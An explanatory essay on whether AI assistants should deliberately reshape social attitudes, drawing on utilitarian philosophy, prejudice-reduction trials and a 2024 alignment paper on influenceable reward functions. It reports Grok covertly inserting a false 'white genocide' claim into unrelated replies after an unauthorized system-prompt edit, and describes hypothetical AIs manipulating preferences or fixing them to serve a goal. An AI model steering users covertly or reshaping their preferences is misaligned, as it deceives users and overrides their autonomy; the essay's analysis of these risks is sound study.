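# Should AI Systems Deliberately Reshape Social Attitudes? Effectiveness, Manipulation and Legitimacy

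## What would it mean for an AI to reshape social attitudes on purpose?

An attitude is a person's lasting favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a food, a tax or a politician. Social attitudes are people's evaluations of one another's groups. Schools, churches, governments and campaigners have long tried to change them, and psychologists have run experiments on such attempts for decades. Conversational AI systems, programs such as ChatGPT that reply in ordinary language, add another means of influence because they can talk privately with very many people about whatever those people bring up. Whether anyone should use them to make people think better of one another depends partly on what works and partly on what a person, company or machine may legitimately do to change someone's mind.

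Suppose most people in a city of one million use the same AI assistant every day to draft letters, plan meals and choose what to read. Its developer has given it the goal of making the sum of everyone's happiness as large as possible, with no restrictions on how it does so. Part of the city's majority is hostile to a minority, and the hostility makes people miserable. If a friendlier majority would raise total happiness, then softening residents' feelings about their neighbours would serve the assistant's goal, just as finding them a cheaper flat or a better doctor would. Should the assistant try to change how residents feel about their neighbours?

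The city is imaginary, and the case is a thought experiment about an AI with a single objective, to maximise happiness. Commercial assistants do not work this way. The thought experiment excludes the usual bad motives, since the developer is not selling anything or trying to win an election. Any remaining objection must concern the influence itself or the chance that it fails.

AI systems already reach very large audiences. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, claimed more than 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, OpenAI's figure was 1.2 billion a week, though Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that people with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once. Even if the true number is much lower, no broadcaster has ever held separate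 conversations with so many people.

### Attitudes, beliefs, norms and behaviour

"Changing how the city feels" could mean at least four different things, and an intervention can succeed at one while leaving the others alone.

Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of a target, whether positive, negative, neutral or mixed. Some psychologists think people construct their attitudes on the spot when asked, but the more common view is that at least some are stored in memory. Strong attitudes last longer than weak ones and affect behaviour more. Eagly and Chaiken, who defined the term broadly in their 1993 book *The Psychology of Attitudes*, distinguish the inner tendency from the responses that express it. A resident who scowls at a neighbour or ticks "very unfavourable" on a form is expressing an attitude, and researchers have to infer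 the attitude from such responses because they can't observe it directly.

The attitude at issue in the city is prejudice. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2021), a review of 418 experiments, uses the word to mean animus, or negative bias, toward a social group and its supposed members. This bias can appear in thoughts, feelings and conduct.

A factual belief is different because it can be true or false. If a resident believes that the minority commits most of the city's burglaries, police records could show whether that is right. One older theory, which Tormala and Rucker call the Expectancy-Value Model, ties attitudes closely to such beliefs. For each trait a person associates with a group, the model multiplies how likely the person thinks the trait is by how good or bad they think it is, then adds up the results. For example, the resident might think a member of the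 minority has a 0.6 chance of being dishonest, which he rates at −3, and a 0.5 chance of being hard-working, which he rates at +2. The sum is −1.8 plus 1.0, or −0.8, a mild dislike. If accurate figures lower the first probability to 0.1, the sum rises to +0.7 and he no longer dislikes the group.

Not all attitudes work this way, so accurate information can't always change them. Tormala and Rucker review experiments in which people came to like meaningless words just by seeing them repeatedly, and others in which pairing a neutral thing with something pleasant or unpleasant changed how people rated it. People also forget much of the information that first gave them an attitude but keep the attitude anyway. A resident may accept the burglary figures and still dislike the neighbours as much as before. Correcting a falsehood is much easier to defend ethically than working on a feeling directly,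 but it may accomplish less.

Norms are standards of typical or desirable behaviour in a group. People act on their perceptions of those standards, but according to *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change*, these perceptions rarely match how often people around them behave that way. The gap can become large enough for a norm to survive with little private support, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Prentice and Paluck (2020), in *Engineering social change using social norms*, describe a campus where norms strongly favoured heavy drinking while most students privately had misgivings. Group discussions let students hear one another's doubts, and excessive drinking fell, most of all among students who were especially open to social influence. Similarly, many residents of the hypothetical city might be quite willing to befriend the minority but think their neighbours would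 disapprove. The assistant could then change a great deal by reporting an accurate survey, without changing anyone's evaluation of the minority.

Behaviour, finally, is what people do, and it follows attitudes only loosely. Richard LaPiere reported in 1934 that American hotel and restaurant proprietors expressed far more hostility to serving a young Chinese couple than they showed when such a couple arrived. A landlord in the city may dislike the minority but still let to them because the flat is empty or the law requires it. Another may like them but refuse because the other tenants would complain. Paluck and colleagues note that a growing number of field trials have changed how groups treat each other without changing what they think of each other. If the objective is measured in happiness, it's far from obvious that an AI should target attitudes.

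### Purpose and the three routes

Any widely used assistant probably affects attitudes a little, whatever its developer wants. The names it gives heroes in bedtime stories might have this side effect, as might the neighbourhoods it recommends for dinner. Shaping is deliberate when someone chooses an output in order to change attitudes. A rough test is whether they would make the same choice if it had no effect on attitudes. By this test, recommending a minority-owned café to a hostile resident is deliberate shaping if the aim is to soften their hostility, but not if the café was chosen for its food.

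The test needs one adjustment for the city, where the software may be making the choice. If the assistant learns from feedback that certain phrasings reduce hostility and so raise measured happiness, and keeps using them for that reason, the shaping has a purpose even though no engineer wrote it down.

Such a system can try to change a resident's attitudes in three ways. One is an open conversation, in which the assistant proposes talking about the minority and explains that it hopes to change the resident's mind, and the resident agrees or declines. This is open influence, meaning the person knows its source and aim at the time.

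Another is hidden steering during ordinary use. A resident asks for help with a history essay or a holiday plan, and the reply includes a flattering example about the minority or leaves out an unflattering one. The resident doesn't know the aim and may not notice the influence. A developer can set this up by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user types anything. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a trial that did this with consenting participants.

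The third route is choosing what people see. Search engines and video platforms already do this when they rank results. An assistant can do it through a daily news digest or a list of suggested questions on its opening screen. Even if every item is true and people read each one attentively, they may have no idea what the system left out. Whether this is open or covert depends on whether the service tells people how and why it selects items.

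A crude example of hidden steering occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa with users of the social network X who had asked about other things. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, describe one user who asked how many times the television service HBO had changed its name. Grok answered, then immediately began discussing South African farm attacks. It did the same when someone asked it to explain a message from the Pope in the terms of a video game. The allegation is unfounded. South African police data suggest that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that theft is the usual motive.

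Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about the same genocide story. Chatbot replies normally vary, but these made nearly identical points, which persuaded Golbeck that someone had hard-coded them, Newsday (2025) reported. xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" early on a Wednesday morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. When Nolan and Smith asked Grok, it attributed its replies to an instruction from xAI to accept the genocide story as real. That account fits the company's, but it deserves little weight on its own because chatbots readily produce plausible explanations of their behaviour.

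The episode was inept as persuasion. Users noticed within a day, and several of the replies mentioned that courts had rejected the genocide claim. A more careful operator would have chosen relevant moments and varied the wording. The press reports document what Grok wrote but include no measurement of what readers came to think. The case does show that one change to a chatbot's instructions can insert a political subject into many unrelated conversations at once, without the users' knowledge or consent.

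Another Grok failure, two months later, looks more like a side effect. The chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand such instructions, and that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. If he is right, nobody chose the message, and it came from the unfiltered online text on which developers first train these models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two incidents apart, and a resident of the city would have the same difficulty.

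### Measuring a change of attitude

Claims that a programme reduces prejudice are only as reliable as the comparison behind them. People who volunteer for a workshop on tolerance are probably more tolerant than others to begin with. Random assignment avoids this problem by using chance to decide who gets the intervention and who goes into a control group without it. The groups then differ only by chance in everything else, including traits no one thought to measure, so a later gap between them is evidence that the intervention had an effect. This evidence is weaker if people drop out, particularly if more of them leave one group than the other.

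For the attitude itself, researchers often use a feeling thermometer. It asks people to rate how warmly they feel toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Suppose 2,000 hostile or lukewarm residents of the city join a trial, half of them talk with the assistant about the minority, and afterwards the control group averages 40 and the other group 44. Four degrees means little until one knows how widely people differ. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual spread of scores in a group, roughly how far a typical person sits from the average. In a 2016 American survey that Paluck and colleagues cite, the SD of ratings of Black people was 21.2. With that spread,

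effect = (44 − 40) ÷ 21.2 ≈ 0.19 SD.

Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare trials that used different scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.19 SD means the average treated resident scores higher than about 57 or 58 of every 100 untreated residents, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Americans' average rating of gay people changed far more, rising from 30.9 to 60.7 over the 32 years from 1984 to 2016, an increase that Paluck and colleagues put at 1.09 SD.

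An average of 44 is still below neutral on the thermometer, which may matter for behaviour. Tormala and Rucker describe a study of American voters in which moving from slight dislike of a candidate to slight liking was associated with a much bigger difference in actual votes than moving from strong dislike to slight dislike. The pattern may not hold for attitudes toward ethnic groups, but it is a reason not to assume that each degree on the thermometer brings the same improvement in how people treat them. Most trials cannot test that assumption. In the experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, two thirds of the outcomes were survey measures of attitudes or beliefs, and only 7% were measures of behaviour. Survey respondents can also guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

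Chance is the other difficulty. With 1,000 people in each group and the same SD, luck alone would typically shift the gap between the averages by about 1 degree, so a gap of 4 stands out. With 25 in each group, luck would shift it by about 6 degrees, and the gap would need to reach roughly 12, more than half an SD, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals prefer significant results, small trials that happened to get a big number are published and the rest are not, so the published average is too high even if every paper is honest. A sign of this publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, and Paluck and colleagues found that pattern in every theoretical approach they examined.

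Researchers can also mislead themselves within a single trial. If a team measures ten unrelated outcomes of a programme that has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant, and the team can then write the paper around that one. Preregistration guards against this by having the team publicly record its hypotheses and main outcomes before it knows the results, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. The record also helps readers find trials that were never published.

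## Would changing prejudiced attitudes raise total happiness?

Moving the hostile residents' average rating from 40 to 44 on a feeling thermometer would not by itself make anyone in the city happier. The case for letting the assistant work on attitudes needs four claims, and a thermometer reading supports only part of one:

- The right action is whichever makes the sum of everyone's happiness largest.
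- Prejudice makes people unhappy, above all its targets.
- The assistant can make prejudiced residents friendlier, and their friendliness would relieve that unhappiness.
- Nothing else the assistant could do would raise the sum by more, after subtracting the costs and risks of the attempt.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should conclude that the assistant ought to try. The claim about the sum is the core of utilitarianism, a family of moral theories that judge actions by the total well-being they produce. Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Hedonists define it as pleasure minus pain, which is closest to the assistant's goal. Preference utilitarians define it as people getting what they want. This disagreement matters a great deal when the plan is to change what people feel and want, though it hardly matters when a council is deciding whether to repair a road.

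### Do the pleasures of prejudice count?

If every satisfaction counts, so does the satisfaction people take in discriminating against others. The philosopher John Rawls made this a central complaint against utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), arguing that a utilitarian must weigh that satisfaction by its intensity, like any other. A utilitarian society may still suppress the desire to discriminate, but only because it is socially destructive and another arrangement yields more welfare, so the minority's protection depends on the result of that comparison.

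Rawls starts instead from the principles people would agree to if they did not know their own particular aims. He argues that they would choose equal liberty, so a person who later finds that he enjoys other people's lesser liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. In his view, interests that require injustice "have no value", so the enjoyment is not weighed at all. Rawls also holds that the basic arrangements of a just society must not tend to produce attitudes contrary to justice, which gives him a reason to worry about prejudice in the city even if it made most residents happy.

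The economist John Harsanyi tried to reach a similar result within utilitarianism. His essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), corrects people's preferences twice before adding them up. Harsanyi first replaces what people want now with what they would want if they had the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. A resident who wants the minority gone only because he wrongly thinks they commit most burglaries would lose that preference at this stage. Harsanyi then removes "clearly antisocial preferences", naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive full information, but he still counts the person's other preferences. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward others, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite.

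Harsanyi cited the philosopher J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart imagines a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others are in terrible torment and is delighted. Smart prefers this universe to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief and grieves, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. He suggests that we recoil because we associate sadism with the harm it does in our world, much as a child who got an electric shock with every taste of cheese would come to hate cheese. On this view, a hostile resident's pleasures are bad only because of their consequences, and they should count toward total happiness.

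*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (Ng, 1999) draws a finer distinction between what people feel about others' lives and what they merely prefer for them. Suppose one of two people must die, and only one of them has relatives who would grieve. Most of us would hope that the one without such relatives dies. The relatives' grief is a real loss and should count in total happiness. A pure preference about someone else's welfare, with no effect on one's own feelings, should be left out because it would count that person's welfare more than once.

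Ng works this out for altruism, but the same arithmetic is more alarming when applied to ill will. If each of 6,000 hostile residents gives a minority member's welfare a weight of −0.001, their combined weight is −6, against +1 for the member's own stake, so every unit of happiness the member gained would lower the total by 5. Ng's rule prevents that result but still counts the discomfort hostile residents actually feel, although Ng concedes that practical difficulties and side effects may sometimes justify ignoring felt reactions too.

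Harsanyi's exclusion requires someone to decide which preferences are antisocial. He praised the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's earlier attempt to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests and regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion, but he offered none himself. In the city, it is hard to say whether a resident who feels uneasy among people speaking another language is malicious. And since "resentment" is on Harsanyi's list, a careless reading could exclude the minority's anger at how their neighbours treat them. Sen and Williams ask how far a theorist can redefine "utility" before the theory is utilitarian only in name. If a judgement about which interests are legitimate comes before the adding up, that judgement, rather than the sum, protects the minority.

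Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has applied this exclusion to AI. Russell wants AI systems whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they don't know at first and must learn from human behaviour. Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* lists ways in which real people complicate this plan, and proposes to "zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". The proposal is one line on a slide, with no supporting argument. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites Harsanyi but still lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open research problems. Learning from behaviour makes it harder to identify the preferences to exclude, because the same behaviour can have different motives. A resident who votes against a new hostel might despise the people who would live there, or might worry that noise will disturb their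 sleep.

### An example with numbers

A hypothetical district of the city has 10,000 majority members and 100 minority members. Among the majority, 6,000 people dislike living beside the minority and lose 1 unit of happiness each as a result. Each minority member loses 10 units because of this hostility and would lose another 50 if the minority were excluded from the district. The example assumes, as any sum of happiness must, that one person's units are comparable with another's.

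Exclusion would raise the majority's happiness by 6,000 units and lower the minority's by 5,000, a net gain of 1,000 over doing nothing. Ending the hostility would raise the majority's happiness by the same 6,000 units and the minority's by 1,000. A third option is to leave the majority alone and teach the minority not to mind.

| Option | Every feeling counted | With Harsanyi's filter | Minds to change |
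|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the minority | +1,000 | −5,000 | 0 |
| End the majority's hostility | +7,000 | +1,000 | 6,000 |
| Teach the minority not to mind | +1,000 | +1,000 | 100 |

If every feeling counts, Rawls is right that exclusion produces more total happiness than doing nothing. A utilitarian can answer that ending the hostility would be far better than either, but that answer depends on being able to end it. If the majority's discomfort and the minority's suffering both shrink in proportion to the hostility, a programme must remove more than a seventh of the hostility to do better than exclusion.

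Harsanyi's filter makes exclusion count as a heavy loss, as he intended, but it also has an effect he did not discuss. Once the majority's 6,000 units are left out, softening 6,000 hostile people produces the same gain, 1,000 units, as teaching 100 of their targets to put up with them. If persuasion uses up any units per person, the filter favours changing the minority it was meant to protect, because there are fewer of them to persuade. At a tenth of a unit per person, the net gain is 990 units from changing the minority and 400 from changing the majority.

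A given rise in total happiness counts the same whether prejudiced people or their targets change their attitudes to produce it. Sen and Williams say utilitarianism treats people as a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks, as places where a quantity is located. Most people would want a rule that the assistant must work on the prejudiced and leave their targets alone, but that rule would come from an idea of fairness or responsibility rather than from adding up happiness.

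### Contentment with little

Teaching the minority not to mind would do deliberately what oppressed people sometimes do to themselves without noticing. Jon Elster, in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, uses the term adaptive preference formation for the way people unknowingly adjust their wants to what is possible, because wanting what they can't have is painful. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour is an example. Elster distinguishes this from learning, in which a person finds out what an option is like and keeps the new preference even after going back to the old situation. He also distinguishes it from the deliberate character planning that the Stoics recommended, in which someone knowingly trains himself to want less.

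Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams make a related point in their introduction, that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives an example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala, was paid less than the men and had no prospect of promotion, but seemed to accept this as how things were. A satisfaction survey at the kiln would have missed most of what was wrong with it.

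Elster tests utilitarianism on the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that industrialization gave people more but raised their hopes even faster, leaving them less satisfied. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must then say that it would have been better if industrialization had never happened. Elster finds this unacceptable because people had also stopped adjusting their wants to their limited circumstances, and he thinks greater autonomy can sometimes justify a loss of satisfaction. "We do not want to solve social problems by issuing vast doses of tranquillisers," he writes. He also condemns "out of hand" the deliberate manipulation of other people's wants, on grounds of autonomy.

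Even if the assistant tries to change only the majority's attitudes, it may alter how minority members judge their own lives. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army in the 1940s, that men in branches with good chances of promotion were more frustrated about promotion than men in branches with poor ones. Minority members who began to get interviews and invitations might likewise expect more and resent the remaining slights more. Their reported happiness could then fall for a time even as their lives improved, and an assistant that relied on those reports would wrongly conclude that the change had been a mistake.

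Preference utilitarians can reject the tranquilliser. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, argues that people want certain facts to hold as well as certain feelings. They want other people's love and respect "in actual fact", and would refuse an illusion of it even if they could never tell the difference. Minority members who want their neighbours' respect do not get it by ceasing to care. Harsanyi's method gives this result because it judges people's lives only by their present preferences, corrected for mistakes. The result therefore depends on when those preferences are consulted.

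### Easier to change the people

An AI told to make people's preferences and the world match could change either one. In 2007 a member of an online utilitarian forum asked whether changing the preferences would be much easier. Building a house for everyone who wants one takes land, labour and years, whereas persuading people that they are comfortable where they are takes only words, if it works. In *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai wrote that a very powerful AI that counts the preferences of everyone who ever exists might persuade us all to be satisfied with things as they are, or replace us with people who are easier to please.

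Counting only the people alive at the moment of decision removes that incentive but creates another problem, because the machine's goal then changes as people are born and die. A machine able to rewrite itself would best serve its present goal by preventing such changes, so it would fix the preferences of whoever was alive that day as the standard for the rest of history. One reader replied that only a badly programmed machine would do this. Another thought there were probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people, so the attempt would not be a disaster. The post is a thought experiment, and no existing system has such powers. Russell's essay treats the milder version as a practical engineering problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

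People may judge a change in their attitudes differently before and after it happens. Smart describes a person who spends his days pressing a switch that stimulates the pleasure centres of his brain. Someone who learns today that he must start doing this tomorrow will be dismayed, though he may know that he will be content once he starts. Smart concludes that "happy" is partly a word of approval, because a speaker who calls the switch-presser happy must be content at the prospect of people living like that. A developer who instructs an AI system to maximise happiness must therefore judge which kinds of contentment are worth having.

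In the city, a hostile resident might refuse in advance to have his feelings softened and be glad of it later. His gladness is weak evidence that the change was right, because the change produced it. His earlier refusal is also unreliable if it rests on false beliefs about his neighbours. Harsanyi would ask what the resident would choose if he knew the facts and had thought it over. In his example of drug addiction, Harsanyi argues that an addict who has reflected and sought treatment really does want to stop, even if he gives in to every craving. A resident who is ashamed of flinching at his neighbours is in a similar position, and softening his reaction gives him what he wants. But this test doesn't justify changing people who know the facts, have thought about it and are content to dislike the minority.

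### Eight standards for an AI that can change people

A developer could build an AI system to judge a change in people's attitudes by the standards they held before it, those they hold after it, or those they would hold on reflection. Other standards are possible too, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) compares eight. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences.

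Engineers usually model such a system as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and the AI receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. A single, fixed reward function represents what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding θ (theta), the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. An action can now alter θ as well as the world, and the same step can have different rewards under different values of θ.

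In the paper's main example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing at +100. If the AI scores each step by how Bob feels at that step, the total returns to zero after the second showing and is positive from the third onward. The paper proves a general version for simple cases in which one irreversible change separates two states of mind. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

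Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably help. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because clickbait earns a click now and disillusions the user only later.

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as he is at each step | Rewards turning him into someone easier to please |
| Final | The person as he ends up | Permits any influence that he approves of afterwards |
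| Initial | The person as he was at the start | Can lock in his starting preferences, or make his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping him improve further, and can still push him off that path |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, provided his preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often leaves nothing to do |
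| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One self chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still move him away from it |
| Unanimity (ParetoUD) | Every self he could become, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as its doing nothing | Often only inaction passes |

An AI that follows the initial standard can still change a person's preferences. This weakness is the least obvious, because an AI that ignores later preferences would seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI serving his original ambition pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences, and keeps him there even though his new preferences rate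 each step at −10.

In the city, the initial standard would have the assistant protect the hostile residents' hostility, and perhaps rekindle it in anyone who began to soften. The real-time standard would favour whichever attitude made residents' days more enjoyable, even if that was contempt. Under the unanimity rule, the assistant would probably do nothing, because a resident's hostile and friendly selves would disagree about any change that brought the neighbours closer. That would respect all of the resident's possible selves, but each minority member would go on losing 10 units. The eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare concern one person's possible selves and leave out the people his attitudes hurt. They think the model could extend to the changing preferences of a whole society, but they leave that work to others.

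Bob's example also shows why more mathematics would not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the influenced state is friendliness toward a minority, many readers who wanted the AI to leave Bob alone will want it to influence him. Their answer depends on which state of mind they think is better, and the formal model contains nothing about that. The team concludes that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The examples are simplified, and the AI in them knows people's preferences perfectly. They show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

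### What prejudice costs its targets

The 10-unit loss for each minority member was an assumption. The real loss is hard to measure, but there is good evidence that it is above zero. Michael Schmitt and colleagues (2014), in *The Consequences of Perceived Discrimination for Psychological Well-Being*, combined 328 correlations from more than 144,000 people. People who reported more discrimination tended to have lower well-being, with an average correlation of −0.23. This is a modest relationship, in which perceived discrimination is associated with about 5% of the variation in well-being. It was stronger for disadvantaged groups (−0.24) than for advantaged ones (−0.10).

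Unhappy people may notice or remember more slights, which would produce the same correlation even if discrimination did no harm. Schmitt and colleagues checked this in two ways. In studies that followed people over time and allowed for how they felt at the start, the correlation shrank to −0.15. In experiments that led people to think discrimination against them was widespread, well-being fell by about 0.25 SD. Blaming a single setback on discrimination rather than on oneself made no reliable difference to well-being. The damage seems to come from believing that discrimination is widespread, so winning over a few hostile residents might do little for a minority member who still expects hostility from the rest. A later review of experiments, *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024), also found that exposure to discrimination harms mental health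 in the short run.

Julia Raifman and colleagues (2017) compared US states that legalised same-sex marriage with states that had not, using surveys of about 763,000 high-school students taken between 1999 and 2015. After legalisation, the share of students reporting a suicide attempt in the past year fell by 0.6 percentage points more than it did elsewhere. Among gay, lesbian, bisexual and questioning students, 28.5% of whom had reported an attempt beforehand, the corresponding fall was 4 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 7. If the laws caused this, they greatly improved well-being, but the study does not show whether they did so by changing classmates' attitudes, by changing what young people expected of their own futures, or through the legal rights themselves.

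Mark Hatzenbuehler and colleagues reported in 2014 that sexual minorities in highly prejudiced American communities died about 12 years earlier than those in tolerant ones. The sociologist Mark Regnerus could not reproduce the result in 2017, though he handled the missing data in ten different ways. Hatzenbuehler's team then found a coding error in their own analysis, and once they corrected it, the link between prejudice and mortality was no longer statistically significant. Prejudice might still shorten lives, but this study does not justify including a 12-year loss in an estimate of total happiness.

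These studies all concern the targets of hostility. None measured whether hostile people become happier when their hostility fades, but in the example the majority received 6,000 of the 7,000 units gained by ending hostility.

Trials of prejudice reduction could answer much of this question, but researchers usually survey the people whose prejudice they hope to reduce and seldom ask the targets of that prejudice how happy they are. Sohad Murrar, Mitchell Campbell and Markus Brauer (2020) came closer than most to measuring this, in six randomised trials with 2,490 students at an American university. They showed students that their peers supported diversity and behaved inclusively. Students from marginalised groups then reported a stronger sense of belonging and better treatment by their peers, and they earned better grades. Belonging is a large part of happiness for many people, but a utilitarian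 would still want to know about the other parts, and about the happiness of the students whose attitudes had changed.

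## How much do prejudice-reduction programmes change people, and for how long?

In the imaginary district, a programme had to remove more than a seventh of the majority's hostility to do better than excluding the minority, assuming the change lasted. Psychologists, economists and political scientists had tested hundreds of programmes that might do this before anyone considered using a chatbot.

Paluck and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019, which reduced prejudice by 0.36 standard deviations on average. On a feeling thermometer where 50 is neutral, that would move someone from 40 to about 48. But Paluck and colleagues do not believe the figure, for reasons that apply to much of the research in this field.

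In 76% of the experiments, researchers tested a "light touch" intervention, one that is cheap, easy to run and takes less than ten minutes. In one, participants watched a three-minute film clip and imagined how a character felt. In many others, they spent a few minutes picturing a pleasant meeting with someone from another group. Nearly two thirds of all the experiments targeted prejudice among college students, and only about one in twenty involved adults in the wider community. Researchers rarely checked whether the effects lasted. They measured prejudice a day or more afterwards in 8% of the 319 light-touch experiments, and a month afterwards in 1%, or about three.

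### How small trials inflate an average

Paluck and colleagues divided the experiments into fifths by how many people went through the programme. The experiments with the fewest people, 25 or fewer, had an average effect of 0.61 SD. The next three fifths averaged 0.42, 0.37 and 0.34, and the experiments with the most people, at least 78, averaged 0.19. Publication bias is the most likely explanation for this decline.

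A made-up example shows how far this can distort an average. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.1 SD, and 100 research teams each compare 25 people who take it with 25 who don't. With groups this small, luck typically shifts the result by 0.28 SD, so a team must measure an effect of at least 0.55 SD to reach statistical significance. About five teams will do so, and their results will average 0.67 SD. Now add ten teams with 1,000 people in each group. About six of them will reach significance, with an average of 0.13 SD. If journals publish only these eleven significant results, their average will be 0.38 SD, almost four times the true effect. Reviewers usually give large trials more weight, which reduces the error but can't recover the 99 unpublished results.

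The drop is much steeper for some approaches than for others. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of experiments.

| Approach | Average effect, all experiments (SD) | Average effect, at least 78 people treated (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining contact, or hearing about someone else's | 0.37 (137) | 0.12 (18) |
| Training thoughts and emotions | 0.35 (107) | 0.22 (25) |
| Redrawing the boundaries between groups | 0.37 (59) | 0.31 (5) |
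| Peer influence and discussion | 0.27 (40) | 0.20 (10) |
| Appeals to values and self-image | 0.41 (35) | 0.29 (5) |
| Anti-bias and moral education | 0.30 (20) | 0.23 (5) |
| Entertainment, such as films and soap operas | 0.43 (12) | 0.38 (5) |
| Diversity training | 0.30 (6) | 0.07 (2) |

The effects of entertainment programmes hold up best, but five experiments are too few to support a firm conclusion. Imagined contact, the most popular approach, loses two thirds of its effect.

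Programmes could also really work better in small trials, if researchers run them more carefully for 20 people than for 500. But one replication suggests that this doesn't fully explain the larger effects. A classic experiment on imagined contact reported an effect of 0.86 SD. When the Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeat well-known experiments, repeated it, the effect was 0.10 SD. Paluck and colleagues also fitted a line to all the results and extended it to an experiment of unlimited size, where the predicted effect was close to zero. That prediction deserves less weight than the 0.19 SD found in the larger experiments, because it goes beyond the data. But 78 people is also a small sample, so even 0.19 SD may be too high.

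### Contact between groups

Perhaps nobody should expect much from a few minutes of imagining. Researchers have studied real meetings between groups for much longer, usually to test the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis. He proposed in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice when the groups meet as equals, work together towards common goals and have the support of the authorities. Estimates of the effect have mostly shrunk as methods have improved.

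Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies in 2006 and found that contact between groups was associated with lower prejudice, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (SD). Only a small fraction of those studies had assigned contact at random, so some of the effect may come from friendlier people choosing to mix. In 2019 Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green included only randomised experiments that measured prejudice some time after the contact. They found 27, with an average effect of 0.39 SD, so requiring random assignment made little difference. But only three of the 27 research teams had recorded in advance how they would analyse their data, and the average effect in those three experiments was close to zero, at 0.016 SD.

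Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, recounts this history and follows up the hint from those three experiments. Lowe, an economist, started from preregistration records rather than journals. A keyword search found 2,483 entries, of which 53 described suitable experiments, and Lowe obtained results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Within each experiment, Lowe counted only the outcomes that the team had named as primary beforehand. These choices made it hard for a team to hide a failure or switch attention to whichever outcome looked good.

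Contact alone improved those outcomes by 0.08 SD. Lowe estimated this by comparing people who differed only in how much contact they had, such as members of mixed and single-group sports teams. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, improved outcomes by 0.13 SD compared with no programme.

Lowe's August 2024 draft, which covered 34 experiments and 35,391 participants, estimated the effect of contact alone at only about 0.05 SD. The final version adds four online experiments, and online contact had effects about 0.25 SD larger than contact in person, so these additions may explain part of the rise in the estimate. In one online experiment, Americans who chatted about the 2020 election with a supporter of the other party showed 0.36 SD less animosity three days later than people who had written an essay alone. The online results look promising for anything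 that works through a screen, but six of the seven online experiments concerned political opponents rather than ethnic or religious groups, and Lowe suspects that online participants may be more willing to give the answers they think the researcher wants.
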